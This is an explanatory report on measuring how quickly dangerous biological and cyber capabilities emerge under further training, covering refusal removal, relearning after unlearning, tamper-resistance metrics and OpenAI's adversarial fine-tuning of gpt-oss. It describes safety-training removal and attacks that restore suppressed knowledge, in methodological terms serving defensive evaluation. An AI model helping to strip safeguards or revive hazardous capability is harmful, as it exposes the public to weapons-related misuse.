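# Measuring how quickly dangerous capabilities emerge under continued training or fine-tuning

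## What it means for a model to acquire a dangerous capability

An AI model that cannot help with something dangerous today may be able to after more training. To measure this change, AI safety researchers train a finished model further, test it at intervals, and record how high its score rises and how much training that takes. A plot of the score against the amount of training is called a learning curve.

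In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model that anyone can download. The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, a set of biology questions that call for long written answers, because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version further to make it as dangerous as they could, and its score on the same test passed that of human experts. Part of the rise came from the end of the refusals and part from better biology, so it is hard to interpret the amount of training between the zero and the expert score without knowing why the released model scored zero. The same extra training left the model short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

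### What happens in training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two of the model's processing nodes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In ordinary training, it predicts the tokens in a small group of examples, called a batch. A program then measures the error in the predictions and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each such update is called a step.

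A thousand training steps in one paper may not be the same amount of training as a thousand in another, because the amount of data in each step depends on the batch size. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) trained models on 9,000 examples in batches of eight, so one pass through the data took 1,125 steps and three passes took 3,375. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used batches of 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, so one step could cover 32,768 tokens, and training on about 305 million tokens took nearly 10,000 steps.

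Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model is trained on a large and varied body of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and acquires most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiology images or polite answers to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning to raise gpt-oss's capabilities, while Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned on written examples.

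Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less compute. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows and, say, 16 columns) and A (16 rows and 4,096 columns). The model then runs on W + BA, and training only has to find the roughly 131,000 entries of B and A, less than one per cent of the number in W. The thin dimension, here 16, is the rank. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA for their attacks, while O'Brien and colleagues ran two attacks with LoRA and two that changed all the weights, and reported the average.

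### Refusal, suppressed knowledge and new learning

When a harm score rises during further training, the model may simply have stopped refusing. Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training can leave the underlying knowledge intact. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge separately in Llama-3 family models, before and after removing the safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with as many as 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

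Dombrowski and colleagues combine the measurements by multiplying them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

Imagine a model that knows 80% of the answers. If it complies with 5% of requests, its effective capability is 0.04; if it complies with 95%, the figure is 0.76. The score has risen nineteenfold and the model has learned nothing. (They call the product a proxy and admit that it may be too high, since a model could be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that supply the accuracy figure.)

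The rise may also come from knowledge that earlier training had suppressed. Unlearning is training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, but it often seems to hide the knowledge instead. O'Brien and colleagues took a model treated with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and fine-tuned it on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia text that they used as harmless, non-biological material. The model's score on questions about biological threats soon recovered. The same text did not raise the scores of models whose pretraining data they had filtered to remove material on biological threats, so the first model's knowledge must have already been in its weights. This kind of return is usually called relearning. A score that stays low under harmless training is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because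 someone may only have suppressed it more thoroughly.

The remaining case is new learning, in which further training supplies knowledge or skill that the weights did not hold. Most people mean this when they talk about a model acquiring a capability. It is the hardest case to isolate because a single training run can end refusals, revive old knowledge and teach something new at the same time. Wallace and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by making an intermediate version of gpt-oss that would answer almost anything but had no special training in biology, so that they could compare the biology-trained model with it. If they had used the released model for comparison, on a test that it mostly refuses, gains from ending refusals would have looked like gains from the biology training.

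Many of the studies that count training steps measure refusal. Zloczower and colleagues, for example, rely mainly on StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful a response is to someone who has made a harmful request. They also track capability, but with 600 questions from four general tests, which cover things like common sense and school science and have no special connection with weapons. These measures suit their purpose, which is to find out how long a safeguard holds and whether breaking it ruins the model, but they don't show when a model that knows no dangerous virology would learn some. The frequently cited result of Lermen and colleagues has the same limit. They undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, which made the model willing to help with harmful requests rather than more capable of doing so.

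If a model's weights already contain dangerous knowledge, refusals are the main barrier between that knowledge and a user, so the number of training steps needed to remove them roughly measures how quickly the capability becomes available. If the weights do not contain the knowledge, the number of steps before the model complies reveals very little about when it will acquire the capability. Readers therefore need to check whether a model whose safeguard "fails within a few hundred steps" showed the dangerous capability or only stopped refusing.

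### What a test like WMDP-Bio can and cannot show

Measuring dangerous knowledge directly would require a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, and publishing that set would help the people it is meant to guard against. Researchers instead use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the most common one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost more than $200,000 to build. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and its biology part is called WMDP-Bio. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

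A multiple-choice test is useful for drawing a learning curve because a program can score it the same way at every stage of a training run, and because models seldom refuse its harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues also recorded only which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so they got an answer even when the model's most likely response would have been a refusal. This separates what a model knows fairly well from what it is willing to answer.

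Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with making a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order. A model may know facts about viruses without being able to rescue a failed experiment. The gpt-oss result on laboratory protocols illustrates this, though it also came from a written test. Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage to the model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' written answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the multiple-choice scores did not show this loss.

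A model that scores low on its own may still be useful to someone who can give it the right paper. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. However, O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search tool good enough to find the paper might not gain much from the model.

Guessing can also inflate scores on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing on a four-choice test gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46% on WMDP-Bio. Their own unfiltered model, which they had trained only until it reached about 50%, scored just four points higher than that. They therefore built two stricter subsets. The first contains the 868 questions left after they removed those that three other language models could answer from the choices alone. The second has 1,076 questions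 and is scored by the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The model never sees the choices together, so it can't pick the longest one.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them harder to corrupt. The models' scores on the threat questions often rose, even though false documents should not teach true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. If they are right, part of the early rise in a WMDP-Bio curve may reflect familiarity with the subject's vocabulary and the question format rather than new knowledge, and a cautious reader would want to see scores on the stricter subsets rise too.

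### Where the question comes up

The most discussed situation is the release of weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of gpt-oss, which is downloaded over three million times a month and whose copies cannot be recalled. The developer therefore has to judge before release what strangers could turn the model into. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open model. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported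 such a test before release. Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to set the capability scores that trigger concern more conservatively, because these developers cannot rely on monitoring or access controls to reduce the risk after release. Tse and colleagues also think the danger from the very largest models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

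A closed model is in much the same position if its weights are stolen. The thief can train it as freely as someone who downloaded an open model, because the developer can enforce its filters and usage rules only on its own servers. But the developer didn't choose to release the weights, so it may never have tested whether further training could make the model dangerous.

Fine-tuning services are a milder case. The company keeps the weights and trains a copy of its model on a customer's data. Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove the safety training from a closed model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises this work and remarks that removing safety training is far cheaper, and irreversible, once weights are public. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the data, cap the amount of training, and withdraw the resulting model if it notices a problem.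 It could use a measured learning curve to choose a reasonable cap.

In the last situation, a developer tests a model, finds it below the danger level, and keeps training it, with no attacker involved. Google DeepMind wrote of Gemini 2.5 Pro that revisions in the following months "could lead to a model that reaches the critical capability level" for helping novices do harm (quoted in O'Brien and colleagues). The developer needs to know how soon its last test will be out of date. This has become more pressing as capability gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining, a shift that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates to the period since January 2025.

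Researchers disagree about which part of a learning curve should guide these decisions. Some think only the highest level a capable, well-funded trainer could reach matters, because anyone who has the weights can keep training. Others think slowing the improvement itself offers protection, because many would-be attackers will run out of data, money, skill or patience before they reach that level. Still others treat the speed of improvement mainly as evidence about the current model, since a score that rises sharply after a little training suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

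## Summarising a learning curve: final level, speed and time to threshold

Each of these views requires a different number from the learning curve, yet several recent papers reduce the whole curve to a single number to rank models. A curve simple enough to solve by hand makes it easier to see what information this loses.

### A curve with three parameters

Suppose a model scores C₀ on a capability test before further training, and its score approaches a final level L as training goes on. The simplest curve of this kind is

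C(t) = L − (L − C₀) exp(−t/k)

Here t is the number of training steps, and exp(−t/k) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows. The score has covered about 63% of the distance from C₀ to L after k steps and about 95% after 3k steps, so a larger k means slower learning.

This curve appears whenever each step closes the same small fraction of the remaining gap. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives one possible reason, using a learner that meets one of K equally common situations at each step and masters it the first time. Repeats become more common as it learns, so the share mastered after t steps is close to 1 − exp(−t/K). If some situations are much rarer than others, the learner takes a long time to meet them, and the curve follows a power law, with small gains continuing for much longer. Specialised biology may be closer to this second case. If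 so, fitting the exponential curve to the early part of a run will probably underestimate the final level.

Forgetting can also limit the final level, L. In Novikov's model, a learner that masters a situation with probability w and loses it with probability u levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, it levels off at 0.75, even though it can master any single situation. L therefore depends on both the model and how it is trained, and a better training method can raise it.

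Real curves are also less tidy than the simple curve. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes intermediate plateaus, where performance barely changes before it rises again. A tester could easily mistake such a plateau for the final level. Other curves are S-shaped, like the sigmoids researchers fit to reinforcement learning. The simple curve is still good enough to show how the different summaries behave.

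The time to threshold comes from setting C(t) equal to a danger level D and solving for t:

time to threshold = k ln((L − C₀)/(L − D))

This works only if D lies between C₀ and L. If D is at or above L, the model never reaches it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that needs no particular curve. It defines the time to threshold as the first weight update at which the model's expected loss (its error on the attacker's data, which falls as the model learns) reaches a stated level, or as infinity if that never happens. A model's resistance to a family of attacks is then the shortest time to threshold among them. A defence that holds for 5,000 steps against nine attacks and 50 steps against the tenth has a resistance of 50 steps.

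### Two invented models

Suppose models A and B both start at 0.30. A learns ten times faster than B, but its final level is lower.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Final level, L | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Time constant, k | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Time to reach 0.55 | about 179 steps | about 693 steps |
| Time to reach 0.70 | never | about 1,609 steps |
| Score at 500 steps | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average score over 500 steps | 0.54 | 0.41 |
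| Average score over 5,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.70 |

If danger begins at 0.55, A is more worrying because it reaches that level in about a quarter of the training B needs. If danger begins at 0.70, only B is a concern, because A never reaches that level under this kind of training, however long it lasts. A tester who stops both runs at 500 steps would find A ten points ahead and miss B overtaking it at about 916 steps.

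In practice too, a change in training can speed up learning with little effect on the final level. In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning and compared several rules for choosing its practice problems. With most of the rules that aimed for medium difficulty, the model improved faster than with random choice, in both training steps and elapsed time. Yet accuracy on a 500-problem test ended at 67.4% with random choice and between 67.9% and 69.8% with the other rules. A test of that size has a sampling error of about two points, so the choice of rule hardly changed the final level.

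### The average score over a run

The usual way to squeeze level and speed into one number is to take the area under the curve and divide it by the length of the run, T. This gives the average score during training. For the simple curve it is

average = L − (L − C₀)(k/T)(1 − exp(−T/k))

T appears in the formula, so the average depends on when the tester chose to stop. For the same two models, A has the higher average over 500 steps and B has the higher average over 5,000. The order changes at about 2,000 steps.

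Reinforcement learning researchers have long known about this weakness. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) pointed out that a very slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will beat a fast one on area if the run is long enough, and recommended the measure mainly for tasks with a definite duration. A fine-tuning service that caps customers' training comes close to meeting that condition, but someone who has downloaded the weights faces no such cap. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) similarly notes that, for curves that plot performance against training set size, the area treats every size as equally likely and can't describe two curves that cross.

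Even with T fixed, the scale of the horizontal axis affects the result. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) describes a contest with a 20-minute limit per task, in which the organisers computed the area under the learning curve on a logarithmic time axis to give more weight to early performance. Suppose a tester does this with A and B over 5,000 steps, on an axis that advances as ln(1 + t/100), so that the first 100 steps count as much as the next 200. A then averages 0.55 and B 0.54, whereas B led by 0.11 on the linear axis.

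The average is still a sensible measure if everyone agrees on a realistic training budget and harm builds up throughout the run. But if a model is dangerous at step 5,000, a low average up to that point doesn't make it any safer.

### Runs that stop too early

Each test run has a limited budget, so it may end before the score reaches the threshold. If that happens in a run of R steps, the run is censored, and it shows only that the time to threshold is longer than R. For each run, a tester therefore needs to record whether the model crossed the threshold, along with the smaller of R and the time to threshold. If a table gives R without showing whether the model crossed, readers may mistake a lower limit for a measured time.

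O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their filtered models with earlier work. In an appendix, they list the largest number of fine-tuning steps tried in each earlier study, and they note that some of those runs continued well after the attack had succeeded. The numbers therefore measure how long the tests ran. In a study listed at several thousand steps, the safeguard may have failed within the first few hundred, or may never have failed.

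A short run also leaves it unclear whether a model has a low ceiling or is merely slow. When t is much smaller than k, the simple curve is almost a straight line:

C(t) ≈ C₀ + (L − C₀) t/k

The starting slope depends on the final level and the time constant only through the ratio (L − C₀)/k, and many different pairs give the same ratio. B gains (0.80 − 0.30)/1,000 = 0.0005 per step at the start, and so does a third model, E, with L = 0.55 and k = 500. After 200 steps B scores 0.391 and E 0.382, and after 500 steps they score 0.497 and 0.458. On a test of 100 questions, where sampling error alone is about five points, a tester could not tell them apart, even though B will eventually pass 0.70 and E will never pass 0.55.

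More questions help, but only up to a point. With 1,000 questions the sampling error falls to about 1.6 points, and B and E still differ by less than one point at 200 steps. The reliable remedy is to keep training until the curve bends. Zloczower and colleagues repeat a useful check from earlier work on attacks against AI models: double the attacker's iterations and see whether success increases. A would pass this check at 500 steps, because its score barely moves between 500 and 1,000. B would fail it, rising from 0.50 to 0.62. (An intermediate plateau could pass the check too, so a pass is evidence of a final level and not a proof.)

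### Runs that end in a broken model

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it will discuss anything but cannot write a coherent protocol, which gains an attacker little. A run can therefore end in one of three ways: the model becomes both capable and harmful, it breaks, or the budget runs out before either happens.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by counting an attack as successful only if the model becomes more compliant with harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. The limit is a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, some models looked harmful on the refusal test but had lost much of the ability that would make them useful to anyone. MMLU-Pro seems a fair indicator of this loss, since when it fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics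 and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. The exact limit is a matter of judgement, and relaxing it to 20% raised the recorded harmfulness, sharply for two of the smaller models.

Statisticians call such outcomes competing risks, because once one has happened the other can no longer happen in the ordinary way. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the idea to language models answering mathematics questions under a token limit. They estimate the probability that an answer is correct, incorrect or unfinished at any given limit, and treat unfinished answers as censored because nobody knows how they would have ended.

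The same method applies to training runs. In a hypothetical set of ten runs of 1,000 steps, four reach the danger level, at steps 200, 300, 400 and 600. Three break, at steps 250, 450 and 500. The other three are still working and below the danger level at step 1,000. The plain summary is that 40% of runs became dangerous within 1,000 steps, 30% broke, and 30% did neither. A tester who drops the last group would report four out of seven, or 57%. Another might keep that group but treat the broken runs as if they had stopped early. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored times, then gives 49%, which estimates the share of runs that would have become dangerous by step 1,000 if none could break.

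The hypothetical question matters to an attacker, who can go back to an earlier copy if the model breaks and train more gently, whereas a patient who dies cannot be treated again. A high rate of breakage shows that the attack works poorly at those settings, but breakage protects the model only if gentler settings also fail.

### TamperTest and the tamper resistance integral

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) combine general ability and dangerous knowledge into a single area. They object that most studies test a model only before and after an attack, so they cannot distinguish a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses from one that collapses at step 50. Dahlgren and Muhamed reasonably consider the first more resistant.

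At each test they compute two numbers. Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is its average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. They multiply the two and take the area under the product:

tamper resistance integral = ∫ (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × capability dt, from t = 0 to t = T

The values they report lie between 0 and 1, so they must have divided the integral by the length of the run, which makes the result an average like the ones above. A high value is good for the defender.

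They multiply safety by capability at each moment before averaging, so that a run gets no credit for being safe and useful at different times. For example, a model might be perfectly safe but useless in the first half of a run, then fully capable but dangerous in the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The integral correctly gives zero, because the model was never safe and useful at the same moment.

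Dahlgren and Muhamed fine-tuned each of eleven models for 500 steps under four attacks that used different training texts. They tested the models at the start and after every 100 steps, with a fixed set of 100 questions per benchmark. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest, at 0.358. The lowest score, 0.145, was for a version of Llama 3 protected by TAR (Tamper-Resistant Safeguards), a method that trains a model against simulated attacks so that later ones will fail. The other two defended versions of Llama 3 scored 0.321 and 0.297.

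The comparison does catch a real failure. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, which on its own looks superb, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing gives 25%. The model probably failed to give a usable answer to many of the questions, and the safety score counts a garbled answer as a safe one. Multiplying by capability exposes this. (The value itself is uncertain, since the results table gives 0.145 and the accompanying discussion 0.161, but the model comes last either way.)

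The middle of the ranking is much weaker evidence. With 100 questions, a score near one half has a sampling error of about five points. A model with safety 0.50 and capability 0.64 has a product of 0.32, which is typical of the upper half of the table. Its capability score rests on three tests, so the error in that score is smaller, about three points, and the error in the product is roughly 0.035. The models in second to sixth place range from 0.334 to 0.297, a difference of 0.037, which is about the size of that error. Repeating the tests during the run does not remove the error, because the questions stay the same. But all the models answered the same questions, so some of the error should cancel in comparisons between them. Calculating how much would require question-by-question results.

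Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the score of one model, Llama 3.1, from 0.314 to 0.292. Dahlgren and Muhamed consider the measure stable because this change is far smaller than the spread across all eleven models. They also report that the best defended model, at 0.321, outperformed an undefended baseline, at 0.316, but that difference is less than a quarter of the change caused by batch size alone. The baseline was Llama 3.1 while the defended models were versions of Llama 3, so even a clear gap would not have isolated the effect of the defence.

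It is also odd that an undefended model ranks first. Dahlgren and Muhamed call a model tamper-resistant if recovering removed knowledge takes extensive training and does little harm to its general abilities, but nobody had removed any knowledge from the Phi-3-Mini they tested. They suggest that its synthetic training data might explain the result, which is possible. A simpler possible explanation is that the integral does not subtract the starting score. A model that gets half of the biology questions right, scores 0.70 on the general tests and does not change over 500 steps will receive 0.35, which would put it second in the table even though it had not resisted anything. Readers also need the value at step zero to know what the attack achieved.

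The horizon matters here, as it did for A and B. At batch size 8, with at most 2,048 tokens per example, 500 steps cover no more than about 8.2 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 305 million tokens. The TamperTest ranking might hold or reverse at that scale.

### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose an area of another kind. They want to know how much trace an unlearned model retains of the data it was supposed to forget. Earlier researchers timed relearning in seconds, which says little about how the model learns. Tran and Woo instead add up how far the model still is from full recovery at every moment of relearning:

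relearning convergence delay = ∫ (error at time t − error after full relearning) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

A large value means that the forgotten material comes back slowly. For the simple curve, with error equal to one minus the score, the integral works out as

delay = (L − C₀) × k

which is the distance to recover multiplied by the time constant. A has a delay of 0.30 × 100 = 30, and B a delay of 0.50 × 1,000 = 500. Tran and Woo prove an upper bound with the same structure for plain gradient descent on a convex loss, that is, a bowl-shaped error surface with no separate valleys. The bound is the starting gap in loss multiplied by a number that describes how badly stretched the bowl is, because gradient descent crawls along a stretched bowl. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bound is a guide to intuition more than a guarantee for them.

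The integral runs to infinity, but in practice Tran and Woo stop after a fixed number of steps and add up the gaps so far, so a tester still has to choose T. They show that, under their assumptions, the part they miss shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. For B, though, stopping at 500 steps would miss about 61% of the total. To make the missed part small, a tester would have to train for several times k, which is one of the quantities the tester is trying to estimate.

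Using the delay also means assuming that relearning always reaches the same final level. Tran and Woo make this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for an image classifier relearning its old training images, but less so for dangerous capabilities. If each model is measured against its own final level, a model that can learn nothing further has a delay of zero, as does one that relearns everything instantly. If A and B are both measured against 0.80, A never reaches it, and its delay grows without limit as the run gets longer.

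Tran and Woo experimented only on image models, some classifiers and one generator. In the classifiers, their unlearning method combined a high delay with little loss of accuracy, and the methods ranked in largely the same order when the step size changed. For the generator they had to use a different training algorithm, Adam, and their additions made relearning slightly faster, reducing the delay from 538 to 517 with one base method and from 530 to 507 with another. They attribute this reversal to Adam's behaviour. Large language models are usually trained with Adam or close relatives of it, so the generator result is more relevant to them. It suggests that a delay measured under one algorithm may not hold under another.

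### What a report should contain

It is safest to publish the full learning curve, starting before the first training step, with general ability plotted beside the dangerous score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the average over a run to a horizontal line drawn through the curve, which hides both sudden drops and steady climbs, and recommends showing every run to readers who want the detail. Individual runs matter especially for dangerous capabilities because an attacker needs only one successful run. If half of the runs climb to 0.80 and half stay at 0.30, the average curve levels off at 0.55 and never reaches a threshold of 0.60, even though half of the runs passed it.

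Anyone who fits a formula to the curve should try more than one, then report all the fitted formula's parameters and how well it fits, as Viering and Loog advise. They also recommend holding back some measurements to check the fit. For a danger forecast, it makes sense to hold back the end of the run, to test whether the early steps predict it.

Times to threshold are easier to use than fitted parameters, but readers may dispute the tester's choice of a single threshold. Taylor and Stone suggest using a range of thresholds, which lets readers look up the danger level they have in mind. A reaches 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 after 41, 110 and 179 steps, while B takes 223, 511 and 693. A is faster to all three but never reaches 0.60. The spacing of the tests limits the precision of these times. A tester who checks every 100 steps would find A above 0.55 at step 200 and would know only that it crossed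 that threshold between steps 100 and 200.

A noisy score can also cross a threshold by luck. A model whose true accuracy stays at 0.50 has an 18% chance of scoring 0.55 or more on 100 fresh questions, and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in ten such tests. The reinforcement learning guide warns of such early crossings and suggests counting how often the score later falls back below the threshold. Requiring two or three tests in a row above the threshold would serve the same purpose.

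Repeating runs also protects against luck. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and colleagues repeated published attacks on two defences, TAR and RepNoise, with different random seeds and training settings, and overturned the conclusions of the original evaluations. A report should therefore give the number of runs, what varied between them, and an interval around each time or score. If at least half of the runs cross the threshold, the report can use the median time even when the other runs are censored, but it can't use the mean because the slowest times are unknown.

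When no run reaches the threshold, a report can still put an upper limit on the risk. Suppose a tester makes five runs of 3,000 steps with different random seeds and none reaches the threshold of 0.70. At 95% confidence, the chance that another run of the same kind would reach it could still be as high as 45%. If thirty runs all stayed below the threshold, that upper limit would fall to about 10%. Both limits apply only to the attack the tester used and only up to step 3,000.

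## The view that the highest level reachable is what matters

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep training it, collect better data or start again with another method, and the developer cannot interfere. On one view, this makes most of the learning curve irrelevant, and a tester should train the model as hard as possible and check whether the highest score it can reach crosses a danger threshold.

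The quantity of interest is then

M = the highest score that a given actor could produce, by any method, in a model that still works

and a release is too dangerous if M is at or above the danger level D. With a single training method the score approaches the final level L, so M is roughly the largest L among the methods open to the actor. If training eventually damages the model, the peak of the curve counts rather than its end, because the attacker can save a copy at the peak. For D = 0.70, the invented model B from the previous section fails this test and A passes, although A learns ten times faster.

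How quickly a model can be made dangerous seems unimportant once its weights are released, because a release is permanent. If a customer of a fine-tuning service needs six months to make a model dangerous, the company has that long to notice, but released weights will still be in circulation then, whatever the developer has learned. Tse and colleagues therefore call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and they want the tests to cover other changes to the weights, such as merging two models. Zloczower and colleagues found that many safeguards that survive a short attack fail when training continues, so safeguards do not clearly give the developer more time either.

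The cost of an attack also matters less if one person can do the work for everyone else. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosts more than 29,000 repositories that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards. People who download these models do not need to train anything. (Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit behind the research that CBS News reported, identified one extremist chatbot but found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use such models.)

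### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues put this view into practice before OpenAI released gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train the finished one much further. They simulated the attacker by applying OpenAI's best training methods to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions.

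The budget is large compared with the cost of the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million, a seven-figure sum like the budget. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but the comparison suggests that the imagined attacker mainly lacks expertise.

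Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems that speed up AI research, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and a little more training would not bring it close.

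For biology, they trained the model to answer specialist questions while using a web browser, and added practice in finding errors in laboratory protocols, where early results were weakest. They also trained it on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of this version. They used other tests instead, most of which also use harmless questions. The table compares the result with the human baselines that Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI reported.

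| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | about 20% | above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (Tacit Knowledge) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a stricter baseline | below both |
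| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | below |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile. This comparison uses only 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, so a score near 30% would have a sampling error of about six points. A model that scores slightly below the expert line on a test this small might actually be above it.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its danger level. On their own four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three. (In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on Tacit Knowledge too, perhaps because the card covers the released version of gpt-oss and Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final one.) SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks,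 ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average.

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser, neither of which helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and the fine-tuned one did not try to use its browser 74% of the time. Wallace and colleagues had trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, to three percentage points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where the model had to plan and carry out an entire attack, every model scored 0% without help.

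The failures were mostly general, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred security puzzles made little difference, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks. They also tried fine-tuning on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next moves, but no alternative added more than four points.

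OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues plotted the score on Gryphon Free Response against training steps, but the group based its decision only on the model's final performance.

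### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method before the release, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR published its account in October 2025. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the urgent recommendation on criteria for High, which METR marked as only partly addressed.

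Some of the changes affected the measured maximum directly. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added the practice in finding protocol errors, which could only help the model on that test. ProtocolQA mattered a great deal because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. An outside reviewer recommended dropping it from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined because dropping it would have left a major gap. It also created TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also falls short of the experts.

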